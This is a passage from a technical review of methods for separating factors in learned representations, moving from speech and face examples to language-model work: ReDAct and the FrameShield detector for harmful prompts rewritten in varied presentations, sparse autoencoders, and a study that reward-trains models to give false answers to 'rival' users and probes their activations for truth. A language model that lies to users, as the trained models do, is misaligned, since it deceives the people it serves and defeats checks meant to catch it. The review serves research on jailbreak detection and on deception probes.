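which together force ac = 0 and bd = 0. Each code can therefore use only one of the measurements, and the labels determine which. The best prediction of P is 0.909x₁, which explains 90.9% at any correlation. Funke and colleagues print the identity matrix as the solution, but predicting P by x₁ itself would explain 90.0%, so the identity holds only up to a scale of 0.909.

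| Objective | Prediction of P | Explained at correlation 0.8 (training) | Explained at correlation 0 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| labels only | 0.807x₁ + 0.140x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| labels and independent codes | 1.066x₁ − 0.460x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| labels and conditionally independent codes | 0.909x₁ | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Requiring conditional independence does one percentage point worse than using labels alone where the training correlation persists, and 3.3 points better where it disappears. Labels alone are the better choice if the correlation is stable. Funke and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to know in advance which correlations a model should not use.

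### Holding the label fixed

In the notation for property and context, the two conditions are

I(Z_P;Z_C|P) = 0 and I(Z_P;Z_C|C) = 0.

Requiring the property code Z_P and the context code to be independent given P, or given C, is closely related to requiring invariance. If the context code determines C, independence given P implies I(Z_P;C|P) = 0, so the property code is invariant to context when the property is fixed. Likewise, if the property code determines P, independence given C makes the context code invariant to the property when the context is fixed.

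The next table compares three possible penalties on five pairs of codes for the bits that agree 90% of the time. All five pairs allow perfect reconstruction. A non-zero value, in bold, means the pair is penalized.

| Property code | Context code | I(Z_P;Z_C) | I(Z_P;Z_C given P) | I(Z_P;Z_C given C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | C | **0.531** | 0 | 0 |
| P XOR C | C | 0 | **0.469** | 0 |
| P | P XOR C | 0 | 0 | **0.469** |
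| the whole recording | C | **1** | **0.469** | 0 |
| P | the whole recording | **1** | 0 | **0.469** |

Among the pairs in the first three rows, full independence rejects the correct one and accepts the two that contain an XOR. The two conditional penalties together accept only the correct pair, but each alone accepts two wrong ones. If a data set has labels only for the voice, only the penalty with P fixed can be used. That penalty protects the property code but lets the context code copy the whole recording, so the method needs labels for both factors.

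Funke and colleagues train with these penalties by shuffling codes within groups:

1. Encode a batch of samples and split each representation into a property code and a context code.
2. Group the samples by their property label. Within each group, form the true and shuffled pairs that a discriminator needs.
3. Do the same with groups that share a context label.
4. Train a discriminator, which also receives the label of the group, to tell true pairs from shuffled ones. Train the encoder to make it fail, while linear classifiers learn to predict each label from its own code.

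Without the grouping, the correct codes for the two bits agree in 90% of true pairs but only 50% of shuffled ones. The best discriminator would be right 70% of the time, so the encoder would learn to avoid the correct codes. But among recordings of voice A, the property code is constant and the word is "yes" in 90% of both true and shuffled pairs, so the discriminator can do no better than chance.

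Shuffling works only for discrete labels, and the computation it needs grows with the number of labels and values. It also works poorly when values are rare. With 100 speakers and batches of 100 recordings, the batch size in the image experiments, most speakers would appear at most once in a batch, so there would be nothing to shuffle for them.

### Tests on images

Funke and colleagues first placed two handwritten digits side by side, each a 3 or an 8, and covered parts of them with grey patches. In the training images, the two digits usually matched. Encoders trained on labels alone, or on labels and full independence, lost accuracy when the digits matched less often in the test, while the conditional penalty gave more consistent results. Without the patches, training on labels alone already works well, because the neighbouring digit is a useful clue only when the digit itself is hard to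 read.

The more realistic test used photographs of faces labeled as male or female and as smiling or not. Funke and colleagues selected the photographs so that the two labels had a correlation of 0.8, with most men smiling and most women not smiling. If both labels are balanced, they agree 90% of the time, as in the two-bit example. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions in each group.

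| Objective | Women, not smiling (common) | Men, smiling (common) | Women, smiling (rare) | Men, not smiling (rare) | Average of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| labels only | 4 | 5 | 33 | 49 | 22.8 |
| labels and independent codes | 24 | 28 | 11 | 26 | 22.3 |
| labels and conditionally independent codes | 9 | 9 | 19 | 25 | 15.5 |

Training on labels alone works for the common groups but fails on half of the men who are not smiling. Requiring full independence improves results on the rare groups but makes nearly six times as many errors on the common ones as training on labels alone. The conditional penalty has the best average, but it still makes at least twice as many errors on the rare groups as on the common ones, so it reduced the reliance on the correlation without removing it.

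With 513 labels per attribute, 5% of the original number, the conditional penalty still did better than the other two objectives when the correlation changed.

### Subtypes within a label

A label often covers several subtypes. "Walking" includes strolling and brisk walking, and some people stroll often but rarely walk briskly. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, studied the case in which the subtype, or "mode", correlates with the context even after the label is fixed. Requiring independence given only the label then forces the representations to lose information about the subtype or the context, just as requiring unconditional independence does when the label and context are correlated.

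Let L be the label, M the subtype and C the context. Apply the earlier inequality to the samples that share a label:

H(M|Z_P,L) + H(C|Z_C,L) + I(Z_P;Z_C|L) ≥ I(M;C|L).

If training removes all dependence between the codes given the label, the codes must lose at least I(M;C|L) bits about the subtype or the context. This is a quantitative form of a proposition in Hu and Chen's paper.

The effect is large in one of their data sets, where the label is whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, the subtype is the digit itself, and the context is its colour. In training, 90% of the 4s and 3s are red, but only 10% of the 8s, 2s and 9s are. Parity and colour share only about 0.01 bits of information, so they look almost independent. Among digits of the same parity, however, digit and colour share 0.50 bits.

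Conditioning on parity worked badly on this data. On test images with the same correlations as the training images, it predicted parity with 70.9% accuracy, compared with 95.4% for labels alone. When the correlations were reversed, its accuracy was 58.5%, slightly below the 60% from always answering "even", since three of the five digits are even.

The proposition does not fully explain this failure. A property code that stores only the parity contains no information about the colour once the parity is fixed, so it incurs no penalty. It also predicts parity perfectly, so an encoder can discard the subtype without losing the label. Hu and Chen argue that subtypes matter for prediction because subtypes with different labels can be close to each other, as brisk walking is to running. That makes the parity-only code hard to learn, especially from noisy data, but not impossible. The low accuracy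 is therefore evidence of how this penalty trains in practice, not of a limit on all encoders.

The damage can spread to factors that have no subtypes. In a simulation with four labelled factors, an encoder trained on labels alone predicted one simple factor with 99.9% accuracy. After conditioning on labels, accuracy fell to 52.5% because this factor was correlated with another factor's subtypes.

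### Finding the subtypes while training

The remedy is to require independence given the subtype instead of the label. Hu and Chen prove that the true codes are independent given the subtype in their model of how the data arise, so a correct split must meet this condition. Data sets rarely have subtype labels, so their method, CoDID, estimates the subtypes by clustering the property codes, which can lead to two kinds of error.

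If a cluster K mixes several subtypes that correlate with the context, the inequality applies within the cluster and the codes lose information. This blurs the boundaries between subtypes, which makes the next clustering worse, and the errors build up.

If the clustering instead splits one subtype into several clusters, the property code keeps its information but also keeps some about the context. Suppose each cluster contains a single subtype, the property code determines the cluster, and the context code determines C. Making the codes independent within each cluster then gives

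I(Z_P;C) = I(K;C) = I(M;C) + I(K;C|M).

The term I(M;C) is the unavoidable dependence between subtype and context, and I(K;C|M) is the additional dependence that the extra clusters cause. With one cluster per sample, there is nothing to shuffle, so the penalty removes nothing. Hu and Chen consider extra clusters less dangerous, because the penalty brings clusters of the same subtype closer together until the method can merge them.

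CoDID trains as follows:

1. Train the encoder, the label classifiers and a decoder without any independence penalty.
2. Within each label, cluster the property codes. The clustering method, a Dirichlet process Gaussian mixture, chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Shuffle the context codes among samples in the same cluster, and train a discriminator and the encoder against each other as before. Also train the property code to predict its cluster.
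4. Every few epochs, cluster the updated codes again, alternately considering merges and splits.

CoDID weights each shuffled pair to reduce the error caused by mixed clusters. Suppose a cluster contains two subtypes, i and j, in equal numbers, and the context is 1 for 75% of subtype i and 25% of subtype j. Shuffling makes all four combinations equally common, at 25% each, but the true frequencies are 37.5% for the two common combinations and 12.5% for the two rare ones. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 correct the mismatch, so the right codes pass the test.

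Since the subtypes are unknown, a small network learns the weights. Training takes a trial step with the current weights, measures how well the resulting codes predict the label and reconstruct the sample, and adjusts the weights to improve both. Samples that need very different weights for the same context probably belong to different subtypes, so CoDID uses the weights to split clusters. In one mixed cluster of digits, this raised the accuracy of the split from 67.8% to 89.2%.

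The weights are trained only to preserve information, so they could also mask a real leak by being small for the shuffled pairs that would reveal it.

### Results on seven data sets

Hu and Chen tested CoDID on three sets of images with known subtypes and four sets of sensor recordings. The image tests reversed the correlations in the training data, and the sensor tests used people or machine conditions that were absent from training. The table gives the accuracy of the predicted label in percent. The "best earlier method" is the best of the 13 methods they compared, chosen separately for each data set.

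| Data set | Label and context | Labels only | Conditioning on the label | Best earlier method | CoDID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coloured digits | parity, colour | 79.2 | 58.5 | 81.7 | 85.2 |
| coloured clothing | style, colour | 77.8 | 61.8 | 79.3 | 84.1 |
| dogs | working or pet dog, background | 55.6 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 68.3 |
| UCI-HAR (phone sensors) | activity, user | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
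| RealWorld (phone sensors) | activity, user | 64.6 | 65.4 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| HHAR (phone sensors) | activity, user | 80.8 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 88.4 |
| MFD (machine vibrations) | type of fault, operating condition | 72.7 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 90.7 |

CoDID did best on every data set, beating the best earlier method by 7.8 percentage points on average. Conditioning on the label did worse than using labels alone on all three image sets and about as well on the phone sensor data.

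Results from simplified versions of CoDID support the account of how errors build up. On the coloured digits, clustering only once gave an accuracy of 79.0%. Repeating the clustering during training, without the weights, reduced this to 77.6%. Adding the weights raised it to 79.1%, and also using them to split clusters raised it to 85.2%.

It is less clear that CoDID works by recovering the true subtypes. On the dog photographs it found about 22 clusters for 20 breeds, but these matched the breeds for only 26% of the images. A version that never revised its clusters matched the breeds for 17% and still reached 64.9% accuracy, more than nine points above using labels alone. Some of the gain probably comes from the other parts of the training objective. In some cases CoDID did better than a version given the true subtypes, which Hu and Chen think may be due to the reconstruction loss. When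 they added a lot of noise to the images, CoDID fell behind that version because the subtypes were no longer recognisable.

### When one factor determines the other

If the context determines the property, H(P|C) is zero, and so is the bound on the property code. A context code that holds all of C then also holds all of P, so a property code independent of it can carry no information about P. The two codes therefore cannot be independent if each keeps all the information about its own variable.

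Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, describe such a case in face recognition. A recognition system stores a template for each person, a list of numbers computed from a photograph. Each person in their data has one gender label, so identity determines gender. A template that identifies the person therefore cannot be independent of gender, and removing gender must reduce recognition accuracy somewhat.

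Their own method does not escape this. It achieves something weaker than independence, since it hides gender only from attackers who have no labelled template of the person. It accepted 82.4% of genuine matches, while the strongest attacker predicted gender with an accuracy of at most 52.5%, where guessing gives 50%. But these attackers had no labelled templates of the people whose gender they had to predict. An attacker with one such template could match it to the person's new template and read off the gender.

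Conditional independence is still a sensible requirement when identity determines gender, but it restricts only the gender code. Given gender, the gender code must contain no further information about identity. Given identity, gender is constant, so a penalty that enforces conditional independence cannot remove gender from the identity code.

This protection disappears if the two factors always coincide. Suppose the only recordings are of voice A saying "yes" and voice B saying "no". An encoder that detects the voice and one that detects the word give the same output for every recording, up to a flip, so every loss in this and the earlier sections has the same value for both. Labels don't help, because the voice labels and the word labels divide the recordings in the same way. The encoders differ only on recordings of voice A saying "no" or voice B saying "yes", and the data contain neither.

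Each recording that breaks the correlation helps to separate the property from its context. Out of 10,000 recordings, about 1,000 are exceptions if the two agree 90% of the time, 100 if they agree 99% of the time, and none if they always agree. If there are no exceptions, the missing combinations have to come from another source, such as new recordings or a transformation that changes only one factor, as when Devbunova varied the layout and purpose of prompts separately.

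## How well do these methods separate factors inside language models?

Missing combinations are easier to supply in text than in speech or photographs, because a language model can rewrite a prompt so that only one thing about it changes. Several groups have used such rewrites to look for separate factors inside language models. Their encoders receive an activation vector instead of the text. This vector consists of the hundreds or thousands of numbers that a trained network computes for a token (a word or piece of a word) at one of its layers. The network's weights stay fixed.

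### What changes when the input is an activation

The activation at a chosen layer is h = φ(x), where φ is the computation of all layers up to that one. If the prompt is x = g(p, c), where p is the property and c is the context, then h = φ(g(p, c)), which is another unknown function of the same two factors. Using activations instead of prompts therefore doesn't rule out the alternative splits. For example, if four prompts give four different activations, P XOR C fits the activations as well as it fits the prompts.

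The network may have discarded part of a factor before the chosen layer. No encoder can restore that part, so a representation now counts as sufficient if it keeps what h contains about the factor. Reconstruction error measures distances between activations, so a factor that moves h only slightly adds little to the error, even if the network's output depends heavily on it. Restrictions on how factors produce h are also harder to defend, since there is no obvious reason why dozens of trained layers should turn two factors into perpendicular movements of h. Most researchers assume instead that each factor adds its own direction to the activation.

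The main gain is a new way to test whether the network uses the information in a code, which prediction from the code cannot show. Researchers can change the code, decode it into a new activation, put that activation back into the network and measure how the output changes.

### ReDAct

Farzam and colleagues use the two-encoder design to separate the request in a prompt from its presentation, in a method called ReDAct. They had the language model GPT-4.1 write variants of published harmful and harmless prompts, changing only the presentation or only the request. Together with the bare requests, this gave 6,269 prompts. Among these prompts, 86,824 pairs share only the request and 89,419 pairs share only the presentation.

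Two encoder heads, each a small network with two layers, turn h into a request code v_R and a presentation code v_S. A decoder of the same depth rebuilds h from both. The loss is

L = L_R + L_S + 0.5·E[(v_R·v_S)²] + E|ĥ − h|².

L_R and L_S are contrastive terms. For the request code v of one prompt, with v⁺ the code of a partner that has the same request, the term is

−log [ exp(v·v⁺/τ) / (exp(v·v⁺/τ) + Σ exp(v·v′/τ)) ],

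where the sum runs over prompts in the batch with other requests and τ = 0.1. It is the error of a classifier that has to pick the partner out of the batch by similarity. The third term of the loss pushes the two codes towards being perpendicular, and the last is the reconstruction error. Farzam and colleagues also added an adversary with gradient reversal.

To check the result, they computed the fraction of the variance in each code explained by grouping the prompts by request or by presentation, where 0 means no association and 1 means a complete association.

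| Language model | Request code, explained by request | Request code, by presentation | Presentation code, by request | Presentation code, by presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Each code is more closely associated with its own factor than with the other, clearly for the request code but only narrowly for the presentation code. In Llama-3-8B, the request explains 0.18 of the presentation code and the presentation explains 0.22. The paper gives two sets of figures for Mistral-7B. In one, the presentation again explains more of the presentation code than the request does (0.23 against 0.19), but in the other it explains slightly less (0.25 against 0.26).

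These numbers don't measure leakage cleanly. Grouping prompts by arbitrary labels explains some variance too, on average (k − 1)/(N − 1) for k groups and N prompts, or about 0.05 for 300 groups among 6,269 prompts. The factors are also associated in the data, because GPT-4.1 wrote many of the presentations for one particular request. Even a code that depended only on the presentation would therefore be associated with the request. A better test would use the pairs of prompts that share a presentation, since an invariant presentation code would be the same for both prompts.

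### What ReDAct's guarantees cover

Farzam and colleagues prove two propositions. The first is that the pairs determine how often each request and each presentation occurs, up to relabeling. This would hold for any encoders.

The second concerns the codes. With unlimited data, τ approaching zero and a flexible enough decoder, the best code v_R for a request R satisfies I(R;v_R) = H(R), and the presentation code has the matching property. The argument is that if two requests shared a code, some wrong partner would be at least as similar as the right one, and the contrastive term could not approach zero. This establishes sufficiency but leaves invariance open, because the right partner only has to be more similar than the wrong ones, not identical.

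Suppose the request and the presentation are two fair bits, and the request code is a point on a circle. The point is at 0 degrees for request 0 and 180 degrees for request 1, shifted by 10 degrees in a direction that depends on the presentation. Partners with the same request are then at most 20 degrees apart, while different requests are at least 160 degrees apart. At τ = 0.1 and with seven wrong partners in the batch, the contrastive term is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with about 1 × 10⁻⁸ without the shift. Both values are practically zero, so the term barely penalizes the shift, even though the shift reveals the presentation completely.

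The perpendicularity term doesn't help either, since perpendicular codes can hold the same information. Suppose the request code is the point on the circle followed by two zeros, and the presentation code is two zeros followed by a point built the same way with the roles exchanged. Each code then determines both bits, the decoder can rebuild every activation, and the whole loss approaches zero as τ does.

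The theorems on shared-factor pairs would rule this out, but they require partners to have exactly equal codes. In ReDAct, only the adversary directly counteracts the shift, and adversarial training often leaves information that a newly trained classifier can recover.

Farzam and colleagues do not aim for zero leakage. They argue that, with limited data and a small network, reducing the inner product can harm sufficiency and reconstruction. It could also remove interactions between request and presentation that a detector of harmful prompts needs. Both are reasonable grounds for a moderate penalty. They also argue that not every request suits every presentation. This argument is weaker, because it implies that the correct codes share information, and codes that share information can still have an inner product of exactly zero.

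### Detecting harmful prompts from the presentation code

FrameShield, the detector built on ReDAct, looks for unusual presentations. It finds the directions that account for 80% of the variance in the presentation codes of about 1,200 harmless prompts, then measures how far a new prompt's code lies outside those directions, after rescaling each direction by its usual spread. It flags prompts beyond the 95th percentile. One version uses the last layer of the language model. The other uses a layer from the second half, selected using 125 harmful and 125 harmless prompts, so it needs some labels.

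The baseline, JBShield, also works on activations and leaves the language model unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the last column, the reference set came from some categories of request, such as fraud, and the test prompts came from others.

| Language model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, selected layer | Selected layer, new categories of request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
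| Llama-3-8B | 75 | 82 | 76 | 83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 73 | 58 | 80 | 72 |
| Vicuna-7B | 60 | 67 | 81 | 73 |
| Vicuna-13B | 63 | 76 | 81 | 59 |
| Mistral-7B | 71 | 79 | 76 | 83 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 59 | 66 | 74 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 | 79 | 94 | 65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70 | 76 | 89 | 75 |

The selected-layer version was more accurate than JBShield on all eight models, and the last-layer version on seven. The F1 results were more mixed. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the selected-layer version scored 0.69 and JBShield 0.75.

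The last column is more relevant to separation. A presentation code without leakage should work equally well on unfamiliar requests, which Farzam and colleagues give as an advantage of the method. But accuracy fell on five of the eight models, from 94% to 65% on Qwen2.5-7B. The drop is consistent with the code still holding part of the request, but a layer that happened to suit the calibration prompts could also cause it. The results also don't show that the separation makes the detector work. Testing that would require running the same anomaly test on the raw activations.

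### Concepts whose true values are known

Requests and presentations have no agreed list of values, so it is hard to say what a correct code for them would be. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by generating sentences from a grammar in which every sentence has four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (three values) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The researchers could also set the correlation between two values. In the main experiments, they made science sentences positive more often than chance, up to a correlation of 1. The training set had 382,459 sentences, and the uncorrelated test set had 1,007. The experiments used two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

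The comparison covers probes, which need labels, and *sparse autoencoders*, which don't. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of many learned directions, called features, only a few of which should be active at a time. This bias toward sparsity is meant to pick out one split among those that fit equally well. Versions differ in how they enforce sparsity; Top-K, for example, keeps only the k most active features. The sparse shift autoencoder, another variant, trains on differences between the activations of two sentences, because sparse changes are provably identifiable under suitable assumptions.

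In the first test, Mueller and colleagues found the feature most correlated with each concept value and averaged these correlations. Scores for probes and one of the autoencoders were steady until the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the training data reached about 0.5. Probes scored highest up to a training correlation of 0.9, then fell sharply. The shift autoencoders' scores stayed level even at a correlation of 1, where the training data give no way to distinguish science from positive sentiment. This may be partly because the average also includes voice and tense, which were never correlated with other concepts.

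By other measures, the autoencoders' features looked well separated but fragmented. Most features responded to only one concept, and a simple classifier could recover every concept from all the features together. But each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier typically needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy.

In the second test, Mueller and colleagues intervened on the best feature for a concept value. They set it to five times the highest activation seen in training and decoded the result into the network. They then used a probe on the last layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value had changed. Their *selectivity* score divides the change in the intended value by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts. A score of 1 means the side effects together are as large as the intended effect.

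| Sparse autoencoder | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard (ReLU) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

At 0.29, the side effects add up to roughly 3.4 times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other concept values, so the average side effect is somewhat less than half the intended effect. The matching score for concepts compares the effect of a concept's own feature on that concept with the effects of all the other features on it. This score averaged between 0.23 and 0.76, though some individual concepts scored much higher, up to 1.67.

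The correlation in the training data doesn't explain the side effects, since raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 improved selectivity in four of the six comparisons. The strength of the intervention might explain some of the side effects, because setting a feature to five times its maximum produces activations that the network would not normally compute.

Mueller and colleagues then changed two features at once and compared the result with the sum of the two separate effects. The sum predicted the combined effect with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. For the shift autoencoders this follows from the set-up, since they work on the last layer, where both their decoder and the probe are linear. For the others, the set-up does not guarantee it. Additive effects can still be unselective. If one feature raises science by 2 and positive sentiment by 1, and another raises positive sentiment by 2, then changing both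 raises positive sentiment by exactly 3, so the effects add without interacting even though the science feature also changes sentiment.

So good separation on the prediction tests did not carry over to control. The evidence comes from four simple concepts in artificial sentences, and it relies on a probe's output instead of text the model would write. The correlational tests gave largely the same results when past tense and passive voice were the correlated pair.

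### One direction for two sources of knowledge

How many directions a split needs is a question of its own. When a language model answers a question about a passage, it can draw on the passage or on facts stored in its weights. Earlier work had found a single direction in the activations that controls which source wins when the two conflict. But the sources can also agree or complement each other. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, prove that one direction cannot measure both contributions. Suppose the activation is

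h = s·u_S + k·u_K + noise,

where u_S and u_K are perpendicular unit vectors, s is the contribution of the supplied passage and k that of stored knowledge. The projection of h on a single direction v is

α = a·s + b·k,

with a = v·u_S and b = v·u_K. If both are non-zero, adding δ to s and subtracting (a/b)·δ from k leaves α the same. The direction that measures the balance s − k, for instance, gives 0 when both sources contribute strongly and also when neither contributes.

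The theorem amounts to one equation with two unknowns. Two directions give two equations, if the right directions are already known. The theorem doesn't supply them, and any plane contains infinitely many perpendicular pairs, as with the rotated Gaussians. Training picks out one pair by using three versions of each prompt, which tell the network to ignore the passage, use only the passage, or consider it. The method runs the network on the "consider" version, replaces the component along u_K with the one from the "ignore" run, and adjusts u_K until the network gives the stored answer. It trains u_S in the same way with the "only the passage" run. Each replacement intervenes on one factor, so it works as supervision.

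The directions must also stay perpendicular, which Islam and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. If the true directions were 60 degrees apart, projecting h onto u_S would give s + k/2, so the measured contribution of the passage would include half of the contribution from stored knowledge.

Their evidence that two directions are enough is weaker than it looks. The share of variance explained reaches 1.0 at two dimensions, but their formula, as they state it, squares the singular values of HHᵀ, where H is the matrix of activations. This raises the singular values of H to the fourth power, whereas ordinary explained variance squares them. For singular values of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, two dimensions explain 81% of the variance by the ordinary formula and 97% by theirs.

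The interventions are better evidence. Islam and colleagues set the two components by hand, with no instruction in the prompt, and compared each model's answers with those it gave when instructed. The answers matched in 83% to 96% of cases across three language models and four question sets.

They also tried to reduce hallucinations, meaning claims that the supplied text doesn't support. Another language model judged 243 of 450 responses to be hallucinated without intervention, 202 when the stored-knowledge component was lowered, 221 when the passage component was raised, and 193 with both changes. They report a p-value of 0.048 from Fisher's exact test for raising the passage component, but that test gives about 0.16 on these counts. The other two reductions remain significant, but their p-values are about 0.008 and 0.001, not below 0.0001 as published. A competing method that doesn't use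 these two directions removed 73 hallucinations, compared with 50 for both changes together, so the plane captures only part of what produces hallucinations.

Islam and colleagues also tracked the two contributions through long explanations, using the scores |s|/(|s| + |k|) and |k|/(|s| + |k|). These always add up to 1, so each score determines the other. They show the balance between the sources but not whether both are strong or both weak, which is the ambiguity the second direction was meant to remove.

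### Activations as mixtures of log-probabilities

The methods so far assume that concepts are directions, without deriving it. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to derive a linear structure from the way language models are trained. A language model turns its last activation f(x) into a probability for each possible next token y, proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where g(y) is a list of weights for that token. Suppose that discrete concepts z₁, …, z_ℓ, such as tense or topic, generate both the text x and the next token, and that text and token are independent given the concepts. The theorem is that

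f(x) ≈ A·[log p(z₁|x); …; log p(z_ℓ|x)] + b,

where the square brackets hold the log-probability of every value of every concept, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. Each concept would then contribute to the activation through how probable its values are, given the text. The concepts may depend on each other in any way. There are three conditions:

- For an activation of m numbers, there are m + 1 tokens whose weight lists differ in m independent directions.
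- The text almost determines the concepts, so H(z|x) approaches zero.
- Different next tokens imply nearly the same distribution of concepts. The difference must shrink faster than 1/|log(1 − e^(−H(z|x)))| as H(z|x) approaches zero.

The proof starts from an exact identity in which the log-probability of a token equals the average of log p(z|x), minus the average of log p(z|x,y), plus a constant for that token. Both averages are over the concepts typical of the token. Subtracting the equation for one reference token from the others gives m linear equations, which the first condition makes solvable for f(x). The second condition lets log p(z|x) be written as a sum over single concepts. The proof then drops the average of log p(z|x,y).

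That last step has a gap. The cited lemma proves that the difference between tokens vanishes for the average of log p(z|x), but this is the part the theorem keeps, not the part it drops. A small example shows that the dropped part can be large. It has one yes/no concept, present half of the time, and two possible next tokens. The first token has probability 0.6 if the concept is present and 0.4 if it is absent. The table compares the true log-odds of that token with the value from the part the theorem keeps.

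| Probability of the concept, given the text | True log-odds of the first token | Log-odds from the theorem's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 99% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 99.99% | 0.41 | 1.84 |

The formula is accurate while the concept is uncertain and fails as the uncertainty vanishes, the reverse of what the second condition suggests. The third condition excludes the bottom rows only by requiring tokens so uninformative about the concept that both columns approach zero. The absolute error then vanishes, but the formula's value can still be several times the true one. Linear mixing of log-probabilities may well be a useful approximation for moderately uncertain concepts, but the proof doesn't establish that the approximation holds in the limit it describes.

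Even if the formula were exact, the mixing would still have to be undone. Many different matrices and components can produce the same activations, especially if there are more concepts than numbers in the activation. Liu and colleagues therefore assume sparsity, as sparse autoencoders do. But their components represent log-probabilities, so a value of 0 means that a concept value is certain, not that it is inactive. Their method, ConCA, instead penalises an approximate exponential of the components, which is close to zero when a concept value is improbable. It also replaces the usual nonlinear encoder with a linear one followed by normalisation.

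Researchers tested ConCA on 27 concepts defined by pairs of words, such as "accept" and "accepts" or "actor" and "actress". For each concept, they trained a linear classifier on the pairs and measured how strongly the best-matching component correlated with its output. The best version of ConCA reached correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80 across five language models, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for three kinds of sparse autoencoder.

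The comparison between methods is fair, but the scores themselves are inflated for all of them. Each method had 32,768 components to choose from. A typical concept had 50 pairs, or 100 words, and the best of that many random, unrelated components would correlate with it at about 0.4. One concept had only four pairs, so a nearly perfect match by chance is likely.

Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the components for 113 tasks, using between 4 and 128 labelled examples. ConCA often scored higher than the sparse autoencoders, but the differences were not statistically significant. Its lead was more consistent on eight tasks whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example through translation or inserted letters. Components that keep their meaning when the rest of the text changes do better on those tasks, so the tasks come closer to testing invariance than the word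 pairs do.

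## How can a wrong separation pass its tests?

A test can reject a wrong code only on samples where the wrong code and the right one differ. In the two-bit example, P and P XOR C are equal in every recording of the word "yes", so a classifier trained and tested on those recordings scores 100% whichever of the two it has learned. Probes for truth and deception in language models have the same problem.

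### Truth or the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which a system prompt gives a language model a secret bit. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite bit. It answers with one letter, and each prompt randomly assigns a letter to each value, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit.

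Let P be the secret bit, and let C be 0 for an ally and 1 for a rival, so the prescribed answer is P XOR C. Suppose someone fits a linear probe for P, a truth probe, on ally trials only. On those trials C = 0, so the prescribed answer always equals P, and a probe fitted to the prescribed answer would be the same probe. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. Only rival trials, where the prescribed answer is 1 − P, can show whether the probe measures P or the prescribed answer.

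The study evaluates probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a probe gives a random trial with bit 1 a higher score than a random trial with bit 0, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1 and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. Exchanging the labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. An ally-fitted probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials therefore has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

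In the main experiment, Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it always gave rivals a false answer. The table shows the AUROC for truth at the final layer, on about 150 held-out rival trials per run.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on allies only | Probe fitted on allies and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
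| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The 1.000 shows that a linear probe can still recover the truth from the activations, so the 0.006 should not be taken to mean that training erased the truth or taught the model to hide it. The better probe cannot be combining the prescribed answer with the user's role, because the true bit is the XOR of those two, and no weighted sum of two bits computes their XOR.

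The models in the last two rows gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so the answer was false about half the time. Their ally-fitted probes mostly tracked the truth. The ally trials don't determine which reading a probe takes, and the reading varied between models and between layers. The ally-fitted probe for Gemma scored 1.000 in the middle layers and reversed only in later ones.

The better probe was trained on about 700 trials and the other on about 350, and Jayabahu didn't compare them with equal numbers. More ally trials might have changed the fitted probe, but they could not have distinguished two labels that agree on every ally trial. Jayabahu also didn't keep the better probe's scores on held-out ally trials, so we can't tell from these results whether it works in both roles.

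A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the input. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the probe fitted on both roles was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 later, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. That delay is evidence against simple copying, but no model in this version lied reliably. Two runs with Llama-3.1-8B reached only 0.87 and 0.96.

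Finally, a model might not use information that a probe can read from its activations. Jayabahu added the better probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations, scaled to as much as 1.35 times the typical activation's length, but at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

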